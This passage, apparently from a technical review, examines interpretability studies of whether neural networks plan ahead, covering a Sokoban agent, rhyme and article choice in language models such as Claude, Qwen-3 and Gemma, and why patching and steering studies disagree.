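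The comparison is crude, however. In one test, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. It normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, and there is no sign that it measures their length. None of these studies shows that the agent represents the whole board as it would look several pushes later, the way a chess program does when it searches.

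Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They argue that the values in the plan channels measure how good a route is, though they acknowledge that these values don't reflect the penalty for each step. The evidence that the agent learned a process for building and selecting routes is stronger than the evidence that it learned a goal.

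On p.b.'s question, the evidence from the Sokoban agent favors a general procedure. The agent builds routes from single steps, so it can assemble a route that never occurred in training. The network's design makes this easier by applying the same weights at every square. Leela's attention heads don't have this built-in uniformity, so we can't infer from the Sokoban result which explanation is right for chess.

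### How far the agent resembles a language model

The agent has about 1.3 million parameters and plays only Sokoban. Its hidden states form a map of the board, so researchers could guess what a plan would look like and where to find it. A language model has no comparable map of the text it is about to write.

The agent can also keep improving a plan by running the same layers again, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. This repetition may not be essential, though, because Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth. Edits could redirect this network too. But it still had a position for each square, and Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer might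 learn a different algorithm.

The Sokoban agent and language models also differ in how they are trained. The reward in Sokoban depends on the whole level, so training directly favours a push that helps much later, whereas next-token training scores each word separately. Reinforcement learning narrows this difference for language models, and Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revisions to those of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to correct its own reasoning this way. But DeepSeek-R1 writes its corrections as text that it can read back, while the Sokoban agent revises its plan entirely within its hidden states.

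## Does a language model choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it?

When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet, it sometimes chooses the rhyming word before it starts the second line, and that choice then affects the words leading up to the rhyme. Smaller open models rarely plan this far ahead. In Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the clearest cases of a later word shaping an earlier one involve adjacent words.

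### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In a rhyming couplet, researchers know where a planned word should appear and how it should sound. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected Haiku to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

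The researchers had trained a replacement for part of the model that computes with 30 million features, many of which represent a recognisable concept. When they traced the output "rabbit" back through these features, they found that much of the computation behind it happened at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", both of which could end the next line. The "rabbit" features then activated other features at the end of the second line, which made the model more likely to output "rabbit".

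To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word when done at the line break, but had no effect at any other token. Suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, because those two features were active only at the line break. The failure of adding "green" elsewhere is more informative, because it suggests that the last word's rhyme depends on the features at the line break in particular.

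They then traced the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". This is better evidence of look-ahead than the change of rhyme, because the later word influenced the words leading to it.

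In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" and let Haiku write the whole line again. Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some lines fit less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% counts only the last word, so it doesn't measure how often Haiku prepared for that word.

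It is also unclear how often Haiku plans a rhyme without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or their features may not have captured the plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as existence proofs.

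Haiku held both "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates at once, and when the researchers suppressed one, it used the other. Haiku may therefore have been searching, but the researchers found no sign that it worked out the line each word would need and compared the results. It may have just used the more active candidate.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the findings of the poem study, which Ameisen also worked on, into a definition of planning. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The first, *forward planning*, is that the representation causes the model to produce that word at some point after the next token. The second, *backward planning*, is that it also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

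Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". If ablating that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because it doesn't use "Austin" to choose "is", which would come next whatever the capital was.

Backward planning is therefore a form of look-ahead, while forward planning alone is compatible with both pre-caching and breadcrumbs. This strict definition excludes some cases that many people would call planning. For example, a model could settle on "Austin" at the word "Texas" and then write neutral words until it reached the place for "Austin". But that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary recall that happens a little early.

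### How a transcoder isolates one word

To change the representation of "accountant" without changing everything else at the same position, Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders*, which Lin and colleagues' replacements for parts of Leela resemble. A transcoder imitates the multilayer perceptron in one layer. If the perceptron receives the vector h and outputs h′, the transcoder computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

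h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where f is a simple non-linear function and h̃′ approximates h′. In the Qwen-3 transcoders, z has 163,840 entries, or *features*. Training rewards an accurate copy but also keeps most features at zero for any given token, which encourages each one to respond to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

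They then build a *feature circuit*, a graph of how features affect one another and the output for one input. The transcoders replace the perceptrons, and an error term makes up for whatever the transcoders fail to copy. The researchers also hold the attention weights and the scaling inside each layer constant. This makes each feature's effect on the next linear, so they can calculate it exactly, but it also means that a circuit can't show how a feature changes the attention weights.

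A circuit is only a hypothesis about which features matter, so Hanna and Ameisen tested the features in the original model. They changed a feature's activation, for example by multiplying it by zero or five, and added the resulting change, W_dec(z_new − z), to the output of the original model's perceptron.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

They designed three tasks in which the form of one word depends on the next:

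| Choice | Example | Next word | Number of examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | accountant | 458 | Only the 14B model chose both forms correctly more than 80% of the time |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | 1 | 360 | Models with 8B parameters or more always chose "is" correctly |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | pulpo (octopus) | 411 | No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time |

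The five models they examined had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In the first task, 353 of the 458 answers need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size in the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 80% only in the 14B model.

The small models could do the subtraction but did not use its result to choose the verb. In the second task, they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the 14B model and a 32B model instead often changed the number to match it.

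In the 14B model's circuits, features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the model wrote the article, and they activated features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen then searched for such planning features automatically. They counted a feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun or its beginning, or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

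The researchers set a model's planning features to zero in examples where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made "an" less likely and boosting made it much more likely, but neither had much effect on examples that needed "a". As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, and boosting them did not help.

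The asymmetry makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and the noun matters only when that default is wrong. It also means that the evidence for backward planning comes from the 105 examples that need "an". In the other 353, the model may represent the noun early but not need it when choosing the article.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". They may therefore already be able to use the noun to choose the article, but often fail to represent the noun in time. The 14B model had many planning features active in both cases.

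The evidence for planning was much weaker in the Spanish task, where the models had few planning features and changing them had little effect. These features responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't directly help the model choose between "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

### Does the noun really determine the article?

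The "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" without any intermediate step. Each feature adds a vector d to the hidden state, and the model scores a word by comparing the final hidden state with an output vector u for that word. Leaving aside the scaling, a feature with activation z directly shifts the choice towards "an" by

z · d · (u_an − u_a).

This could be positive just because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. The model would then need only a general tendency to write an article, and the noun feature would lead it to choose "an" over "a".

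Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating their interventions with all other features held at their original values, to isolate the planning features' direct effect. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must pass through other features, presumably including those for "say *an*". In a separate test, they boosted the planning features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so boosting the noun feature doesn't reliably produce the article.

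Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Choosing "an" would then be like choosing the first token of "Colosseum", which depends on the whole word but which we wouldn't usually call planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models behaved similarly with "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less plausible as a single unit.

This reply makes the objection less likely as a general explanation, but the concern remains because "is" and "1" are also adjacent. Even if the model stores the words as a unit, its choice of "an" counts as look-ahead under the definition used here, because it depends on a word the model has not yet written. But storing them as a unit would affect how far the result generalises. If choosing an article is similar to spelling a word, it is weak evidence about whether a model can prepare a sentence or an argument.

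A small test in Chinese also gives some support for backward planning. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. For ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features for the planned noun with those from another sentence. The smallest model switched to the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and larger models did so in up to 52%. Direct effects alone were about half as large, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

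*What's the plan?* (2026) tested a much wider range of models. It steered 23 language models towards particular nouns as they answered questions, and all of them shifted towards the matching article before writing the noun, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen-3 or to transcoders. But a steering vector calculated from questions about a noun may also carry information about its article, so the result is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest models always write "a" when they aren't steered.

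A researcher quoted in a discussion of Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives a similar example, in which Claude answers "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. The researcher calls this "very, very small scale planning" and points out that next-token training rewards it.

### Longer plans in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen used couplets to test whether Qwen-3 plans over a longer distance. They had a 32B model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics and asked the other models to add a second line. About 60% of the 14B model's lines rhymed, or 80% including pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

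The circuits of the larger models suggest that they mostly start the second line before choosing how it will end. In one example, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Partway through the second line, features that recognise the approaching end of a line of verse became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, and features for the sound "-ayed" then became active in the second line. The model began to search for a word with that sound only after this.

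Early in the second line, the researchers boosted the features for an approaching line ending, and most models then rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The researchers also suppressed these features in couplets that the models normally completed with a rhyme. All but the smallest model then rhymed in fewer than 20% of lines. So Qwen-3 depends on this late process to rhyme.

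The end of the first line still influences the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features there and added those from a different couplet, the 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets the condition for forward planning. The effect is fairly strong, since even the 14B model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each line the model had written under steering and from each original line. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should be more likely to produce that rhyme when continuing the steered line. With steering still on, it was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either line. Without steering, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, even when continuing the steered line. The model had therefore done little to prepare for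 the new rhyme in the words leading up to it.

Steering did change the words before the rhyme, though. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than a randomly sampled line did. A representation of a later rhyme can thus affect the words before it without making them fit that rhyme any better. A rhyme is also a weaker constraint than a specific word, since many words end in "-ayed" and a line may need little preparation for one of them. The test is evidence against strong backward planning, but it could miss a small adjustment. In the largest models, the results did shift slightly in the direction expected from backward planning.

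In a minority of couplets, the circuits contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, the model normally wrote that a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature boosted, it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream", in which the words before "dream" lead up to it.

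A continuation counted as a success if it contained the word, was coherent up to that point, and had adapted the preceding words to fit. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model succeeded in at most about 10% of cases. People judged the adaptation on a sample, while Claude judged coherence and agreed with a human reader 80% of the time. The phrases span only a few tokens, and the added features came from poems rather than from the stories. The experiment shows that a larger model can build a short phrase around a word someone puts into its hidden state, but not that it normally does so in prose.

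Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 has several separate planning mechanisms, not one general ability. A model learns to anticipate a noun when choosing between "a" and "an" because the choice is common and affects its loss, but preparing a line for its rhyme may reduce the loss too little for a small model to learn it. This would explain why forward planning appears in smaller models than backward planning, which needs an additional mechanism for each kind of context.

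### Telling planning from improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried to find planned words without deciding in advance how far ahead to look. They studied Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with two billion parameters, and split its activations into features with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct activations at a single place. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it passes two tests:

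- The later token is among the words that the feature promotes most.
- Subtracting the feature's direction from the hidden state changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature promotes the later token but has an effect only immediately before that token, they call it *improvisation*. They exclude cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model might just be copying it, and cases where the intervention produces nonsense.

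Given the line about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed both tests. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sound "-et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Gemma thus improvised an acceptable rhyme, so a good couplet is not evidence of a plan. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) also found that the line break had no causal role in Gemma-2-2B, while *Where's the Plan?* found one in the much larger Gemma-3-27B.

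Programming tasks produced more signs of planning. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. In one of the 13, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list, then an instruction to sort by element 1. When the researchers suppressed a feature promoting "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The comma makes sense only if another instruction follows, so the model seems to have planned that instruction before writing the comma.

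Another example is less convincing. For a task that asked for the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, the researchers traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" is the 18th token, right after a general instruction to write a function, and the words "tetrahedral number" come later. A hidden state can't contain information from later tokens, so this feature cannot have represented a plan for the formula. It may have some other role that the intervention disrupted. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features pass both tests even though most of the words those features promote are unrelated to the task.

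Their second test is also weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition. It requires the words in between to change, but not to suit the later word. In Qwen-3's couplets, steering the rhyme changed those words without making them suit the rhyme. The 13 tasks are therefore better read as possible cases of planning, some stronger than others.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base model. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. They infer that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans it can already form. However, the tasks labelled as planning may simply be harder, which would also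 produce the base model's lower score on them.

### Evidence from newer Claude models

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku. They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. At the line break, before Opus had written the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. Such descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers also tested this one with an intervention.

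They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into hidden states and added the difference between them at the line break. With strong enough steering, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

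This extends the evidence for forward planning to a newer model but provides little evidence about backward planning. In the published example, "like a starving rabbit" became "like a ferocious mouse", and "like a" suits either animal. The choice of poem also weakens the result, because Anthropic published the couplet in March 2025 and Opus may have recalled the line from training instead of composing it.

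Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) has a clearer example of backward planning, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." A *Jacobian lens* assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden state, based on how a small change in the hidden state affects, on average, the model's tendency to produce that word now or later. The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line.

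The researchers then measured how strongly the hidden states pointed towards "fight" and "light", swapped the two values, and changed nothing else. The line now ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". "Morning" comes before the rhyme and suits "light" much better than "fight", so the later word appears to have influenced the earlier one.

But the exchange took place at every token, including the one just before "morning", so it doesn't show that the model relied on a choice made at the line break. "Morning" and "light" are also closely associated, and adding "light" to the hidden state might directly make "morning" more likely, just as "accountant" might have done for "an". Hanna and Ameisen's test, which keeps only the direct effect, could distinguish this from a process in which the model works back from the rhyme.

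## Why do studies of rhyming disagree about which models plan?

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about open models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models and found that only Gemma-3-27B relies on information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models and call implicit planning a "universal mechanism" that appears in models with one billion parameters or more. Yet the two studies' measurements mostly agree when they test the same model at the same position. The remaining disagreement is largely about which results count as planning.

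### Replacing the hidden state at the line break

Ma and Rui gave Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models the first lines of 1,200 couplets to complete, and trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest model of each family, the probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion parameters, it was not clearly different from zero.

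The probes may succeed at the line break only because attention has copied the end of the first line there, so Ma and Rui used activation patching. They wrote pairs of first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear," that differ only in the last word. They saved a hidden state from the "fear" run, put it in the same place in the "fright" run and let the model finish the couplet. The patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The two words in each pair are close in meaning, so the patch changes the sound much more than the subject.

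They used five pairs of lines and took 20 samples for each. These are the success rates for some of the models when they patched all layers at one position:

| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59% | 2% |
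| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes can decode the rhyme from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, but replacing it there hardly ever changes the rhyme the models write. They can still attend to the last word of the first line.

Patching Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers one at a time showed where the difference arises. Patches at the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patches at the line break began to work, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Before that depth, the line break does not yet carry the rhyme, so the model can overwrite a patch there. Afterwards, later tokens get the rhyme from the line break, so a change to the last word comes too late to have much effect. The 63% is a rough estimate, because the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

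Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. One head in layer 30 puts about 99% of its attention on the last word. Patching the top three heads together had almost no effect, but patching five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they replaced only the last word's state and recorded what the five heads wrote to the line break. When they inserted only these outputs into an otherwise unmodified run, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Random sets of heads had no effect.

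This identifies the route well, though with only five pairs of lines. It is less clear what information the heads carry. They may carry only the sound of "fear", in which case the line break passes on a fact about the first line. A plan in the stronger sense would be a choice of rhyme word, such as "appear", made early enough to affect the words before it. The patching experiment measured only whether the rhyme changed, so it doesn't show whether the model made such a choice.

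### Adding a rhyme at the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues worked with ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". They averaged the hidden states at one position over 85 lines from each family and calculated a steering vector from family 1 to family 2:

s = 1.5 · (average for family 2 − average for family 1)

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and position that worked best.

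The simplest measure of steering is how often the second line ends in the target rhyme family. In most models, steered lines did so about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the original line. Steering did substantially worse only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

They also measured how much steering affects the words before the rhyme. At each token, they compared the unsteered probabilities p with the steered probabilities q by calculating

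KL = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ],

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero if steering makes no difference. They counted the share of tokens in the second line where it exceeded 1, and the share where the most likely next token changed. Both shares were generally higher in larger models and in models tuned to follow instructions.

Steering a model towards a new rhyme can change the earlier words in a line without making them fit that rhyme, so Maar and colleagues added a test they call regeneration. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. With the first line gone, the model has no rhyme to match. If it still supplies a word from the target rhyme family unusually often, the preceding words must make such a word more likely. In one example, steering towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where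 true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line. Without steering, all the models regenerated the right family more often than chance, and the rates with steering were similar.

This is better evidence of backward planning than a changed rhyme, but two other explanations remain possible. Many lines in the "-ight" family may be about night or light, so the averaged vector could carry that subject and directly make "golden" more likely. A model without a plan might also end its line as soon as a rhyming word happens to fit. The preceding words would then predict the rhyme even though the model had not chosen them to lead up to it. Maar and colleagues did not test either explanation.

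In their question-answering experiment, steering towards a noun also shifted the article before it. They used 20 nouns in pairs such as "elephant" and "whale", calculated each steering vector from 13 questions per noun, and added it near the end of a new question. However, when the new question strongly suggested "elephant", steering towards "whale" produced that word much less often than a question about whales would.

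A small experiment on Gemma3 27B partly addresses the concern that such a vector may carry the article itself. The model read "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and continued an answer that began "Now there". Without steering, it wrote "are 3". With steering towards 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" in the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the vector changed the number in some way other than through the verb.

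Steering worked unusually well on that question, though. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "is" in only 9.4% of samples and "1" in 9.0%. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb in 52.8% of samples but never produced the number 3, so the vector seems more likely to encode the verb than a planned answer.

### What patching and steering can each show

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching can test whether activations are necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to restore it, depending on which run supplies the activations. A patch that stops the model from rhyming with "fright" shows that the original state was necessary, while one that makes it rhyme with "fear" shows that the new state was sufficient. Ma and Rui counted only the new rhymes. But a patch can produce a new rhyme only if no intact copy of the old one outweighs it, so a high rate of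 new rhymes also suggests that the model normally depends on that position.

Steering adds to the original state instead of replacing it, so it shows only whether the model would respond to the information if it were there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering vector a "control handle", which is not necessarily a variable the model computes with. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) likewise asks for evidence that later computation uses the edited value in the way the proposed interpretation requires.

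The difference between patching and steering could explain the disagreement if models responded to steering at the line break but not to patching there. Ma and Rui tested this by repeating their experiment with steering vectors, using the same multiplier of 1.5. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, though steering at the last word worked in both. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The choice of method therefore affects how strong the evidence is, but doesn't explain why the two studies reach different conclusions.

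### Why the position matters

Most of the disagreement comes from where the studies make their edits, and the data from both support this explanation. The claim that planning is universal is based on edits at the last word, which work in almost every model, while the claim that only Gemma-3-27B plans this way is based on edits at the line break.

Edits at the last word are weak evidence of planning. In an early layer, replacing the state at "fright" with the one at "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to that, even if it attends to the word only at the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues' steering vectors have the same problem, because at the last word they typically worked best in lower layers.

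The line break is also an imperfect test. A model could choose "night" while reading "fright", the last word of the line, and keep that choice there instead of at the line break. Gemma-3-27B may use the line break only to pass on a sound. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, the model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme well. It did badly only when they blocked both. The model can therefore get the rhyme from either position, though it normally relies heavily on the line break.

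Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, so size alone does not determine which models use it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not at the line break after the second, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at line breaks.

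### Differences in edit size and prompts

The same steering multiplier can produce edits of very different sizes in different models. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, measured steering vectors in three of the models that Maar and colleagues had studied. Before multiplication, the vectors' lengths were 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering halved the rhyme rate in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B, and matching the sizes of the edits did not remove this difference between model families. However, Jacopin always steered at 80% of the model's depth, while Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model. Because edit sizes vary so much, it is risky to rank models by their response to steering. This variation probably doesn't explain why the line break matters in so few models, because patching has no strength setting and gives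 the same pattern.

The prompts differ too. Ma and Rui's prompts include the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model cannot adapt those words to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues let the model write the whole line. Neither study tested whether this matters, but Jacopin patched the line break in Gemma 2 2B and let the model write the whole line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. At least in this small model, letting it write the whole line did not make the line break important.

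Two studies disagree about whether Gemma 2 2B can be steered towards a chosen rhyme, and the conflict remains unexplained. In the earlier study, Jacopin steered the model towards 20 groups of rhymes, and it produced the target less than 0.5% of the time in every group. The same method did work on a fact, changing the answer "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%. Maar and colleagues report that they could steer rhymes in all their models. The reason may be that Jacopin used four-line poems while Maar and colleagues used couplets, but no one has compared the two directly.

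### What counts as a plan

The studies also use different criteria for success. A changed rhyme shows at most forward planning, and the Qwen-3 couplets showed that changes to earlier words are not always a sign of backward planning. In an extreme example from another of Jacopin's experiments, steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

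Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3 using a test similar to regeneration, whereas Maar and colleagues found signs of it in the same model family. A likely reason is that Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place when the model supplied the missing word, so the model could find a rhyme whether or not the second line led towards it. This might have hidden a modest effect. They also steered with features for individual sounds, which are less likely than an averaged vector to contain information about a subject. Both explanations are inferences, since no one has applied the two tests to the same lines.

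Studies also disagree because some look for a planned word and others for a planned sound. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote specific words and concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhyme. Maar and colleagues count the same model as planning because they could steer its rhyme family, the group of words that share a rhyme. When they tried to steer towards "night" rather than "light", which are in the same family, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models may represent the sound of a coming rhyme well before they select a word.

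### An experiment that could decide

A better test would combine the patches of Ma and Rui with the regeneration measure of Maar and colleagues. Researchers would patch the last word and the line break together, so that neither keeps the old rhyme, and let the model write the whole second line. They would then remove the first line and the rhyming word and check whether the remaining words lead towards the new rhyme. Word pairs such as "fright" and "fear" would change the rhyme while keeping the subject nearly constant. A fixed line length would prevent the model from stopping at the first convenient rhyme.

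In a second condition, the patch would take effect only when the model is about to write the last word. A model that improvises should switch to the new rhyme easily, because it has not prepared for the old one. If the model plans, its earlier words already lead towards the old rhyme, so it should switch less often or produce a less natural line.

Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B would be the most useful models to compare. If both prepared equally well for the rhyme, the handover to the line break would be one way to implement a shared ability, as Maar and colleagues suggest. If only Gemma-3-27B prepared well, the handover would be a much better sign of planning than the ability to rhyme.
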